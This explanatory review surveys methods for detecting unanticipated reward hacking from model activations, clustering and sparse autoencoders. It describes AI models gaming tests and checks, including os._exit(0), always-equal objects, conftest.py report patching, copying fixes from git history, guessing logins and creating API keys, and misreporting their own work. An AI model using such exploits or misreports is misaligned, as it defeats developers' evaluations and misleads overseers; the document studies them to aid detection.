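# Finding unanticipated reward hacking from model internals without labelled examples

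## Reward hacking and what it means to find it without labels

Reward hacking is getting a high reward without achieving what the reward's designers intended. It arises mainly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. It also arises in benchmarks, which score a model without training it on the result. Language models that write software are a much-studied case, because an automatic test suite usually does the scoring and a model can pass the tests without writing correct code. An exploit is one specific way of hacking a reward, such as ending the test process early with an exit code that signals success.

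Developers usually look for exploits they already know about. Newer research tries to find exploits nobody has listed by sorting the vectors that a model computes while it works. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis behind this research, which is that a model computes in a systematically different way when it exploits a loophole than when it does the task. If so, the difference might be detectable in the vectors even when the model's text looks innocent.

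### The reward used and the reward intended

Wang and colleagues call the reward used in training the proxy reward, $\hat R$, and the reward the designers intended the true reward, $R$, which is often unavailable. Suppose ten tests grade a coding task and $\hat R$ is the fraction that pass. An honest attempt fixes most of the fault and passes seven tests, so $\hat R = 0.7$, and since the code does seven tenths of the job, $R = 0.7$ as well. Another attempt fixes nothing and ends the test process with a success code, so $\hat R = 1$ and $R = 0$. If a fifth of all attempts use this exploit and the rest are like the honest one, the average $\hat R$ is 0.76 and the average $R$ is 0.56. If training then raises the share of exploits to four fifths, the average $\hat R$ rises to 0.94, which looks like improvement, but the average $R$ falls to 0.14.

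Something similar happened on two reasoning datasets in the gradient-fingerprint experiments, where training accuracy rose steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. Wang and colleagues name several sources of such gaps. An automatic checker may accept wrong or incomplete output, a prompt may leak the answer, or the set of possible answers may be so small that the model can score well by guessing. A leaked answer can leave little trace in the model's written reasoning. In one of their maths problems, the prompt contained the correct answer in disguised form. The model wrote a plausible derivation that arrived at 6 and never mentioned the hint, but it answered 5 when the hint was removed.

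### Why monitors mostly find what they were told to look for

Developers monitor models with rules, judges and probes. A rule matches a fixed pattern in a trajectory, which is the full record of one attempt, including reasoning, actions, tool results and answer. A judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a text shows a given behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors with labelled examples. Each method needs a description of the behaviour it should detect, which is code for a rule, a prompt for a judge and a set of labels for a probe.

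The limit is clearest with rules. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) used a rule for ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. The rule flagged edits to test files and matched 297 of 26,375 actions. It is precise, but it misses agents that left the tests alone and wrote special cases into the program, which also happened in the data.

A judge can miss an exploit that nobody has described to it, even though it brings general knowledge to whatever it reads. The best-known example in this literature comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a software project with a known fault and has to write the fix. These projects keep their history in a system called git, and the command `git log` lists past changes. When the developers of the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 first evaluated it, they used outdated copies of the test environment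 whose history still contained later changes, including the human-written fixes. An agent could run `git log`, find the fix and copy it. Zhong and colleagues took a trajectory in which an agent had done this, showed the `git log` action word for word to Claude Opus 4.6, and asked whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious or problematic. The judge said no and called the command "a routine investigation step". When they asked it again with a description of the known exploit, it flagged the action immediately.

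This is one trajectory and one judge, and it is not obvious what the judge got wrong. Running `git log` is routine. It was an exploit here because the history contained the answer, and the second prompt included both that fact and the idea that agents were abusing it. So the case may reflect missing information as much as a failure to recognise something new. In practice the two tend to occur together, because people who have not thought of an exploit do not tell the judge the facts that would expose it.

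However, a strong judge can apparently do well with only a general notion of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues prompted several judges to look for cheating without giving them worked examples. GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning at length, reached an AUC of 0.967. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking trajectory receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one; guessing gives 0.5.) Adding six worked examples lowered its AUC to 0.926, and may have narrowed what it looked for, but raised that of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini from 0.619 to 0.684. The original prompt did, however, say that modifying tests is never acceptable, which covers one of the main exploits in that data.

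### New exploits keep appearing

All this matters more when the list of exploits is far from complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model released with two levels of safeguards) documents such a case. In part of its training, the model operated a graphical desktop. Some tasks opened on a login screen and the prompt gave no suitable credentials, so attempts that guessed common ones, such as "admin" and "admin123", earned more reward. In more extreme cases, the model created new API keys, the codes that let one program use another, to get past the login.

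Anthropic's staff noticed this relatively early in the training run, while reviewing transcripts by hand. They then built an evaluation from environments without the fault. Every Claude model they tested tried to guess login details in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of attempts. An audit of all the computer-use environments flagged around half as either rewarding hacks or leaving them accessible. Anthropic had tested environments for exploits before using them, but with older models that were not capable enough to find these. It had also not rechecked old environments after improving its tests.

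Anthropic reports low rates from the same run for cheating it already knew how to describe. One classifier flags episodes in which the model gets answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials and is rewarded for it. On a large family of coding environments, it flagged about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. The login screens were desktop tasks, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Together they show that training can actively reward an undescribed behaviour even when the rate of a described one is low.

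The login case is one of several. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two hacks by Claude Mythos Preview that the company had not seen before in its AI research evaluations. In one, the model moved the computation out of the function being timed, so the timed call only looked up a result. In the other, it found the grader's test set and trained a forecasting model on it. People reading a model's trajectories can also miss hacks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming trajectories of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader because the model's account of its work seemed honest, but the model had misstated the numbers its own code used. The post reports a couple of days' work, and peralice describes the results as very tentative.

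### Activations, clusters, features and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation or hidden state. The usual notation is

$$h_t^{(\ell)}(x,y) \in \mathbb{R}^m,$$

the vector of $m$ numbers at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ of the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. A model with 32 layers and $m = 4{,}096$ computes about 131 million such numbers over a response of 1,000 tokens. To compare whole trajectories, researchers commonly pick one layer and average over the $T$ tokens of the response:

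$$v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(\ell)}.$$

Two tokens with activations $(1,4)$ and $(3,0)$ average to $v = (2,2)$. The drawback of averaging is that an exploit that takes up ten tokens in a thousand contributes only one per cent of the result.

K-means clustering sorts vectors into $k$ groups, where the user chooses $k$. It looks for group centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ and an assignment $c(i)$ of each vector $v_i$ to a centre that make

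$$\sum_i \lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The standard algorithm assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. Given the one-dimensional points 1, 2, 9 and 10 with $k = 2$, the best grouping is $\{1,2\}$ and $\{9,10\}$, with centres at 1.5 and 9.5. With $k = 3$ the algorithm has to split one of the pairs. It returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data contain that many.

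A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes each activation apart instead of putting whole activations into groups. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $f_j$, the amount of direction $j$ present, is never negative, and it is zero for most $j$. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimise $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$ while keeping each direction at length one. The first term measures the error in the copy, and the second is a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of each direction used. Suppose the dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the activation is $(3,4)$. The first two directions reproduce it with amounts 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. The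 third reproduces it alone with amount 5, for a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours using the third. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers usually describe it by reading the texts on which it is most active.

A linear probe also measures activations along a direction, and the formula is simpler:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $w = (2,-1)$ and $b = -1$, the activation $(2,1)$ scores 0.88 and $(0,1)$ scores 0.12. The difference lies in where the direction comes from. A probe's $w$ is whatever best separates the examples that somebody labelled as hacking from those labelled as honest. K-means and the SAE see no labels; they respond to distances and to regularities in the activations, whatever those happen to reflect. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, accordingly treats probes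 and SAE features as interchangeable in use, as interpretable directions for asking which training data produced a behaviour.

Probes can be very effective once a problem is known. The interpretability company Goodfire studied a version of the OLMo 2 7B model that had learned, from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to comply with certain harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing the training examples that a probe flagged cut this behaviour by 63%. But someone had to know about the behaviour to build the probe, and Goodfire proposed a separate method, unsupervised clustering of behaviours, for finding such problems.

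### Where labels enter an unsupervised method

Researchers call k-means and SAEs unsupervised because the algorithms take no labels. But labels or prior knowledge can still enter a study when researchers select the texts, train the representation, choose which groups to examine, or name those groups.

The choice of texts can make reward hacking much easier to find without labels. Wang and colleagues planted a loophole in their maths and coding data, then focused on checkpoints (saved copies of the model from points during training) where hacking was present but not yet dominant. An algorithm set to produce two clusters therefore had two sizeable kinds of behaviour to separate. Detection got worse when the share of hacking passed 90%, because the clustering favoured more even groups. Choosing what to compare has a similar effect. Hodoscope contrasts agents' actions between groups, so a user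 who compares impossible tasks with ordinary ones has already decided where to suspect hacking.

How a representation is trained determines which things count as similar. An SAE learns directions from its training text, so adding many transcripts of a known exploit makes a feature for that exploit more likely. Zhong and colleagues, who work from short summaries of actions, tuned the summarising prompt on 19 hand-picked examples until actions with the same purpose landed close together. None of the examples involved reward hacking, so the tuning didn't introduce information about any exploit, but it did build in the decision to group actions by purpose.

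An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, far more than anyone will read, so they have to be ranked. Ranking them by the difference between two checkpoints uses no labels, but ranking them by agreement with a judge's verdicts depends entirely on labels. Tuning can also introduce labels, though less visibly. When Zhong and colleagues compared their method with HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, they gave HDBSCAN the minimum cluster size that best recovered the known exploits on each benchmark (128, 256 and 2). As they point out, a real user has no labels to tune against, so HDBSCAN's scores are an upper bound on what it would achieve in use.

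Naming a cluster is the hardest step to do without labels, because clustering produces only a list of members, not a description of what they have in common. Wang and colleagues took the 16 examples nearest the centre of each of their two clusters, had a strong language model mark them as hacking or not in place of a human expert, and applied the result to the whole cluster. They acknowledge that this is a small amount of supervision, which the methods they compared against do not use. The labeller was not told what the loophole was, but it was told to look for reward hacking. It could also make the same mistake as the judge in the `git log` case. Without information about what the history contains, a labeller may well mark a tight cluster of ordinary-looking commands as benign.

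Even a study that used no labels at any of these points might still find only what its researchers expected. Readers can check whether a method uses labels by reading its description, but whether a finding was unanticipated depends on what people knew when they set up the study. Researchers who plant a loophole fully anticipate it, however few labels the algorithm uses, because they know there is something to find and have a test ready for whether they found it. Conversely, a supervised judge with a broad instruction to look for cheating can flag an exploit that nobody had described.

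Whether a reward hack is unanticipated also depends on which list of known hacks it is compared with. Using Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues discovered that agents on a benchmark called Commit0 were copying code from the git history, a previously unknown flaw in that benchmark. The same exploit was already publicly known on SWE-bench. Anyone claiming to have discovered reward hacking therefore has to specify whether the kind of exploit is new or only its occurrence in a particular benchmark.

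## Choosing the trajectories, the comparison and the ground truth

Before running any algorithm, researchers have to decide which trajectories to study, what to compare them with, and how much text each vector should cover. To know how well the method worked, they also need ground truth, which is the best available independent judgment of whether a trajectory contains reward hacking.

### Live runs and testbeds

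Trajectories can come from a live training run, where nobody knows which exploits the model has found, or from a testbed, where the researchers know the exploits and can hide them from whoever does the analysis. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two live training runs in which a language model learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. Each run had 25 batches of 128 trajectories, for a total of 6,400 across both. The analysis found behaviours that nobody had listed, including bugs in the environment, but there is no way to tell how many it missed. A testbed lets researchers count the misses, but it usually contains only a few exploits.

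One of the most useful testbeds for work on model internals comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on competitive programming problems and released the environment along with some checkpoints. A program called pytest grades the submitted Python code, and there are three ways to fool it:

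- **Equality bypass.** The solution returns an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
- **Process exit.** The solution calls `os._exit(0)`, which ends the test process with a success code before pytest has checked anything.
- **Test-report patching.** The submission includes a file named `conftest.py` that changes pytest's own reporting, so that failed tests appear as passed.

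In the institute's "prompted" setting, the prompt describes all three exploits and tells the model not to use them, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use them anyway. In the other main setting, the model first trains on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, and the prompt never mentions them. Both Olmo models learned to hack in this second setting, but both GPT-OSS models failed to. The document setting seems better suited to testing discovery, because in the prompted setting an analyst can read the list of exploits in the prompt. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the hacks are few and easy to memorise. A model that repeats the same three exploits may well produce tidier clusters than one whose hacks vary more.

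*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter tests so that no honest solution could pass. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected $f(2)=4$ might now expect $f(2)=5$. In the "conflicting" version, the suite includes both tests. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems. The instructions tell the agent to prioritise the specification over the tests, so any pass counts as cheating. Agents passed by editing the tests, writing special cases for them, redefining how values compare, or recording extra state, such as a call count that let a function return a different answer the second time.

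A pass is strong evidence of cheating here, though not quite proof. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded altered tests that either the original human fix or an empty fix could pass. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them. When they hid the tests from the agents, a few passes remained. Most of these seemed to come from agents writing more general code to accommodate unexpected tests, which is hard to call cheating.

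TRACE (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*) covers far more kinds of hacking. Of its 517 trajectories, 249 are benign and the other 268 cover 54 kinds of hack, including some that don't tamper with the tests, such as raising a time limit instead of speeding up the program. That is only about five trajectories per kind, or somewhat more because many contain several kinds, so a clustering algorithm has few examples of each. The benign trajectories make good controls because many of them imitate a particular hack without containing it.

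The main drawback of TRACE for work on internals is that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories on request. If a researcher feeds them through another model, the activations are those of a model reading about a hack, which may differ from those of a model carrying one out. The trajectories may still be useful, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a monitor on similar synthetic text and it detected a model's own hacking.

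Other collections trade off variety and certainty differently. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) contains 3,632 exploit trajectories from 331 environments with graders that agents had fooled. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds exploits into existing environments so that a program can check whether the agent used them.

### What to compare with what

Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one holds the tasks and the starting model fixed, and should reveal behaviour that training introduced or amplified. In the institute's environment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu sampled one response from GPT-OSS-20B to each of 1,995 problems before training and again afterwards. They confirmed five hacks before training, and their rules flagged 970 responses afterwards. But training also changes the length and format of the responses and the model's skill at the task, and any of these could dominate the difference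 in activations.

A better control is a second model trained the same way but with the exploits disabled. Golechha and colleagues trained such models to measure whether hacking made models misbehave elsewhere. This control would also help here, because whatever the two late checkpoints share probably comes from ordinary training. But someone has to know the exploits to disable them, so the control is not available for a live run with unknown exploits.

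The late checkpoint is also hard to choose in advance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with two known loopholes, and noted when the share of attempts that involved hacking first reached half. This point varied substantially even between repeated runs with the same settings, and models that hacked more at the start did not always reach it sooner. A step number that worked in one run is therefore a poor guide to the next, and saving many checkpoints is safer than relying on two.

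Comparing different models on the same tasks can reveal an exploit that one model uses much more than the others. The Hodoscope method of Zhong and colleagues places agents' actions on a two-dimensional map and calculates, for each group $g$ and point $p$,

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions near $p$ and $K$ is the number of groups. If one model has a density of 0.06 at some point and three others have 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the difference is $0.06 - 0.02 = 0.04$. If all four have 0.06, it is zero, however bad the behaviour. On Commit0, at least five models had benefited from the leaked git history, and the exploit stood out because one of them, MiniMax-M2.5, relied on it so heavily.

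Models also succeed on different tasks, which can distort a comparison of their hacking rates. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing trajectories. On SWE-bench Pro, it confirmed hacking on 73% of the 49 tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed and 11% of the 36 that Fable 5.1 passed. A model that stops exploiting a task often fails it instead, so the task drops out of the count. But Fable 5's rate was still 67% among the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the difference in passed tasks explains only about 7 points of the fall. The audit did not equalise access to git history or the network, so some differences between models may reflect differences in access.

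The distance between activation vectors from two separately trained models means little, because the models do not share a coordinate system. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by having one separate model, Gemma 3, read all the trajectories. This makes the vectors comparable, but they can contain only information available in the text, so the comparison would probably miss an exploit concealed by the model that produced the trajectory.

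The remaining option is to give one model two sets of tasks, for example by comparing GPT-5's behaviour on ImpossibleBench's altered tasks with its behaviour on the originals. This removes differences between models, but an agent facing contradictory tests may also express confusion, rerun the tests more often or dispute them, all of which is honest. Some runs on the original tasks also contain hacking. ImpossibleBench reports that a judge flagged some of these runs, and that most of the flagged transcripts read by hand were cheating.

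### Units, layers and whose words to count

A single vector per trajectory is convenient because a verdict usually applies to the whole attempt, but averaging can hide a brief exploit. Smaller units help to locate it. Zhong and colleagues treated each tool call as a unit. In the SWE-bench data, only 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions (2%) involved `git log`, but they formed a visible group. For written reasoning, a sentence is also a sensible unit, since deciding to cheat may take only a sentence or two.

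Ustaomeroglu and Qu computed a vector for every token, which can show where in a response the hacking starts. They then needed a rule for classifying the whole response, so they flagged any response with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7, a cutoff they describe as exploratory. Small units such as tokens also produce many near-duplicates, because neighbouring tokens come from the same passage, so a cluster of 5,000 tokens may come from only a few responses.

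Pooling combines the values from many tokens into one, and the choice of method affects what stands out. Yan and colleagues split trajectories into overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens and pooled each SAE feature over a trajectory in four ways. Suppose a feature has the values $(0,0,0,8)$ in one short text and $(2,2,2,2)$ in another. Both texts have the same sum, 8, the same mean, 2, and the same yes-or-no record of whether the feature was active. Only the maximum, 8 in the first and 2 in the second, distinguishes the brief spike from steady activity. The maximum is therefore the natural choice for a short exploit, though a single irrelevant token can also make it high. The sum grows with length, so a model that only becomes wordier during training will seem to show more of almost every feature.

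There is no standard choice of layer. Yan and colleagues used a middle layer because earlier work had found the most meaningful features there. Wang and colleagues' gradient-fingerprint method selects the five layers whose representations differ most from the previous layer's, which requires no labels. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a supervised monitor that combines several layers into one verdict per response. On a testbed, researchers could also keep whichever layer best recovers the known hacks, but that would use labels for tuning, as with HDBSCAN's cluster size.

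At any layer, the choice of tokens matters because a trajectory mixes the model's own text with the prompt and with tool output, some of which other people wrote. In the institute's prompted setting, every trajectory, including the honest ones, contains a description of the three exploits. Including those tokens could produce a "reward hacking" cluster that reflects the prompt rather than anything the model did. Yan and colleagues therefore counted features only in the agent's own output. Ustaomeroglu and Qu included prompt tokens when they clustered, so some of their clusters may reflect the instructions. Excluding prompt tokens doesn't entirely remove the prompt's influence, because the activations on the model's own words still depend on all the preceding text. Excluding tool output can also discard useful evidence, such as the fix that a `git log` command revealed.

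### Three kinds of ground truth

Fixed rules are quick to apply and consistent. For the institute's environment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched each final answer for a `conftest.py` file, an exit call, or an equality method that always returns true. They did not run the code, so an exploit counted as hacking even if it would not have worked on the grader. The rules also missed some signs of hacking. On 553 test responses, their monitor raised 14 apparent false alarms, but a judge had marked passages related to hacking in ten of them. In one, the model committed to the equality bypass but never reached a final answer, so there was no code to search.

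Rules can also flag innocent behaviour as hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) flagged any change to the test files in a set of programming tasks. In six cases Gemini had deleted the test script, but its solution was correct and it was probably tidying up. A more basic problem for discovery is that finding an exploit the rules do not cover counts against a method.

A judge can label individual tokens by marking the passages where hacking occurs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had Claude Sonnet 5 copy out the sentences in which a model committed to an exploit and, separately, those in which it only considered one. These labels depended on the rules, because they told the judge whether the rules had flagged a hack and counted tokens as hacking only if the rules had. They sent responses that the rules classified as honest to the judge only if the reasoning contained hacking-related keywords.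 They also excluded from scoring the passages that only considered a hack and the edges of hacking passages. Excluding ambiguous text is reasonable, but it probably makes the token-level results look better than they would if every token were scored.

A judge may also miss cheating when the agent gives a plausible excuse for it. In one ImpossibleBench task, the agent had to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated option names. It wrote code that gave priority to an outdated name, as the altered test required, and justified this as "backward compatibility", which the judge accepted as legitimate.

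The swapped-hint test is based on what the model does instead of what it writes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used it for problems whose prompts leak the answer. (The paper's detection method, TRACE, is unrelated to the benchmark.) The model attempts the problem once with the correct hint and once with a false one. The response counts as hacking if the answer is right only with the correct hint, and as honest if it is right both times. This is stricter than removing the hint, since the false hint gives a model that relies on hints a wrong answer to copy.

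The test can catch hacking that leaves no trace in the written reasoning, but it can also count a model as hacking by chance. Suppose a model ignores hints and solves a certain problem 60% of the time. It will be right with the correct hint and wrong with the false one in $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$ of paired attempts, and each of these will count as hacking. Repeating both attempts several times would help. A false hint might also mislead a model that would otherwise have solved the problem honestly. And the test only works where researchers know about the hint and can change it. Wang and colleagues had no hint to change for logic questions with a few possible answers, where the loophole was guessing, so they used GPT-5 as a judge.

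Human review does not settle every case either. Two of the researchers on the benchmark audit independently labelled 39 trajectories as legitimate or unearned passes, and agreed on 34. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25, because most trajectories received the same verdict and chance alone would have produced agreement on about 83%. One labeller was consistently harsher. Luo and colleagues report that their automated judges matched the humans on all 31 trajectories where the two agreed on a finer three-way label, but this excludes the eight hardest cases, where the humans disagreed.

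### How rare the behaviour is

About half of the trajectories in TRACE contain hacking, as do about half of the trained model's responses in the institute's environment. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that required tools and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. A new exploit in a live run may be much rarer, at least until training amplifies it.

A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of trajectories will appear about 10 times in a sample of 10,000. If k-means sorts that sample into 64 clusters, the average cluster has about 156 members, so even if all 10 cases fall in the same cluster, they may be a small minority of it. Yan and colleagues did most of their analysis on 900 trajectories, and a random sample of that size would miss a behaviour this rare about 40% of the time ($0.999^{900} \approx 0.41$).

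Errors in the ground truth also matter more when hacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 trajectories are hacks, a rule that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.5% of the 9,990 honest ones produces about 50 false cases, so five in six of the trajectories it flags are honest. If 5,000 were hacks, the same error rate would add only 25 false cases to the 5,000 real ones.

Using smaller units makes the imbalance worse. If each of the 10 trajectories contains one exploit among 50 actions, the analyst is looking for 10 actions in 500,000. Researchers can improve the odds by concentrating on late checkpoints or on tasks where they suspect a loophole, though this brings prior knowledge back into the search.

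## Clustering hidden states

The most direct way to look for unanticipated exploits in a model's activations is to cluster the activations and read some of the text that produced each cluster. Researchers used this method on small classifiers before they tried it on language models. They wanted to find out whether a classifier was reaching its answers for the wrong reasons.

### Origins in image classification

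*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) describes a way to find backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker teaches a network by tampering with its training data. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limits, so that the trained network classifies any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the network relies on different features to classify these pictures than it does for real speed limit signs, so its activations should differ too. For each label, they took the activations of the last hidden layer, compressed them to 10 numbers per picture and ran k-means with $k = 2$. On handwritten digits, with a tenth of the data poisoned, the two clusters separated poisoned from clean pictures with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering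 the pictures themselves gave only 58.6%, so most of the separation came from what the network had learned.

K-means also splits clean data in two, so finding two clusters does not show that one is poisoned. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and have the new network classify it. The new network mostly gave poisoned digits their true labels and clean digits the labels they already had. This check is hard to apply to reward hacking, because retraining a language model takes a lot of compute and a trajectory has no true label to recover. Comparing cluster sizes takes less compute. Data under a poisoned label split into a large and a small cluster, while data under a clean label split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. But this comparison assumes that the bad examples are a minority, which may not hold late in a training run. According to *An Overview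 of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean examples also do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

The backdoors were planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They clustered explanation maps instead of activations. An explanation map divides a classifier's output $f(x)$ among the pixels of the picture, so that the pixels' shares $R_p$ add up to it:

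$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

One classifier's maps for pictures of horses fell into four clusters. Two of them showed the classifier relying on a source tag, a piece of text on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from reading individual maps. But when they clustered another network's maps for aeroplanes, they found that the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the usually plain blue padding added at the edges to make pictures square. They had missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

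### Why raw activations cluster badly

A language model's activation at a given token depends heavily on which token it is. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) sorted the raw activations of GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems into 64 clusters, and the model moved to a different cluster every 1.3 tokens on average. In a much smaller model, activations for the word "and" lay close together even when the topic of the surrounding text had changed from a football match to a rainstorm. Clusters like these mostly group activations by word, so someone looking for a plan to cheat would have to piece it together from many clusters.

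Averaging over sentences removes some of this noise, but the clusters may still not match the categories a person would use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses k-means to group sentence averages from agents' reasoning into 12 clusters. Their normalised mutual information with independent labels of each sentence's function was only 0.131, where 0 means the clusters carry no information about the labels and 1 means each determines the other. HDBSCAN, which can leave points unassigned, classed 77.1% of the sentences as noise. However, the mix of k-means clusters changed substantially once an agent had committed to an action, so the clusters captured something about its behaviour that the labels may not have covered.

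### Learning a state that predicts the next one

Ustaomeroglu and Qu address this problem with Representational Effective Theory (RET), which learns a short summary of the activations so far, called a macrostate, and then clusters the macrostates. The name comes from physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking its molecules.

The method leaves the language model unchanged and trains two small networks on its activations. An encoder $f_\theta$ reads the activations at one middle layer up to token $t$ and outputs a macrostate

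$$z_t = f_\theta(h_{1:t}) \in \mathbb{R}^{128}.$$

For GPT-OSS-20B, each activation it reads has 2,880 numbers. A predictor $T_\phi$ then tries to calculate the next macrostate from the current one alone. Training minimises the average error over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of tokens that have a successor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \left\lVert T_\phi(z_t) - f_{\bar\theta}(h_{1:t+1}) \right\rVert_1 .$$

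The formula uses no labels. The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the target. If each macrostate is two numbers, a prediction of $(0.5, -0.2)$ for a target of $(0.4, 0.1)$ has an error of $0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4$.

The encoder can trivially optimize this objective by outputting the same macrostate for every input, which makes prediction perfect. To discourage this, the target comes from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slowly moving average of $\theta$ and are not trained directly. The trivial solution is still possible under this formula, but it did not occur in the experiments.

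The objective should favour information that lasts, because it is hard to predict the next word from 128 numbers, but a model that is expanding a polynomial will probably still be expanding it one token later. On the maths problems, RET's 64 clusters lasted about 4 tokens at a time, and 12 broader groups lasted nearly 12. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had one language model describe the course of a response from its text and another describe it from the sequence of groups alone. A panel of other models rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 5.74 out of 10 on average. Descriptions based on SAE features scored 3.52, and those based on a type of SAE whose features are trained to change slowly over time scored 4.86.

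This preference could make exploits harder to find, because a summary that keeps whatever persists across many tokens may lose an exploit that takes up only a few.

### From macrostates to named groups

In November 2026 Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied RET to reward hacking in the UK AI Security Institute's coding environment, in the setting where the prompt describes three exploits and forbids them. They trained the encoder before the model had learned to hack, using GPT-OSS-20B's activations on imitation responses that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote to the coding problems. They then froze the encoder and applied it to the responses the model wrote after reinforcement learning. They fitted the clusters on 1,026 of these responses, named the clusters using another 275, and kept 553 for testing.

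They prepared each macrostate by subtracting the average macrostate $\mu$ and scaling the result to length one:

$$\tilde z_t = \frac{z_t - \mu}{\lVert z_t - \mu\rVert_2}.$$

Subtracting the average matters because macrostates may all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose the average is $(10, 0)$ and two macrostates are $(11, 1)$ and $(11, -1)$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.98. After subtraction they become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with a similarity of 0. Scaling then removes differences in size, so only direction matters.

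K-means sorted these vectors into 64 clusters. A second algorithm then repeatedly merged the clusters with the closest centres until 12 groups remained. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had chosen these numbers in their earlier work to keep the results detailed enough to name and short enough to read. On the maths data, halving or doubling the number of clusters changed the groups no more than refitting with identical settings did.

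A separate language model, GPT-5.6-sol, then named all the clusters and groups. For each cluster it received up to 60 short excerpts from the validation responses, starting with those clearly closer to their own cluster's centre than to any other. It received no verdicts about hacking and was told only to identify each cluster's theme. This is less supervision than in the gradient-fingerprint experiments, where Wang and colleagues asked their labeller to look for reward hacking. One cluster contained about 1.2% of the validation tokens, and its first excerpt was about an object whose equality method returns true for any expected answer.

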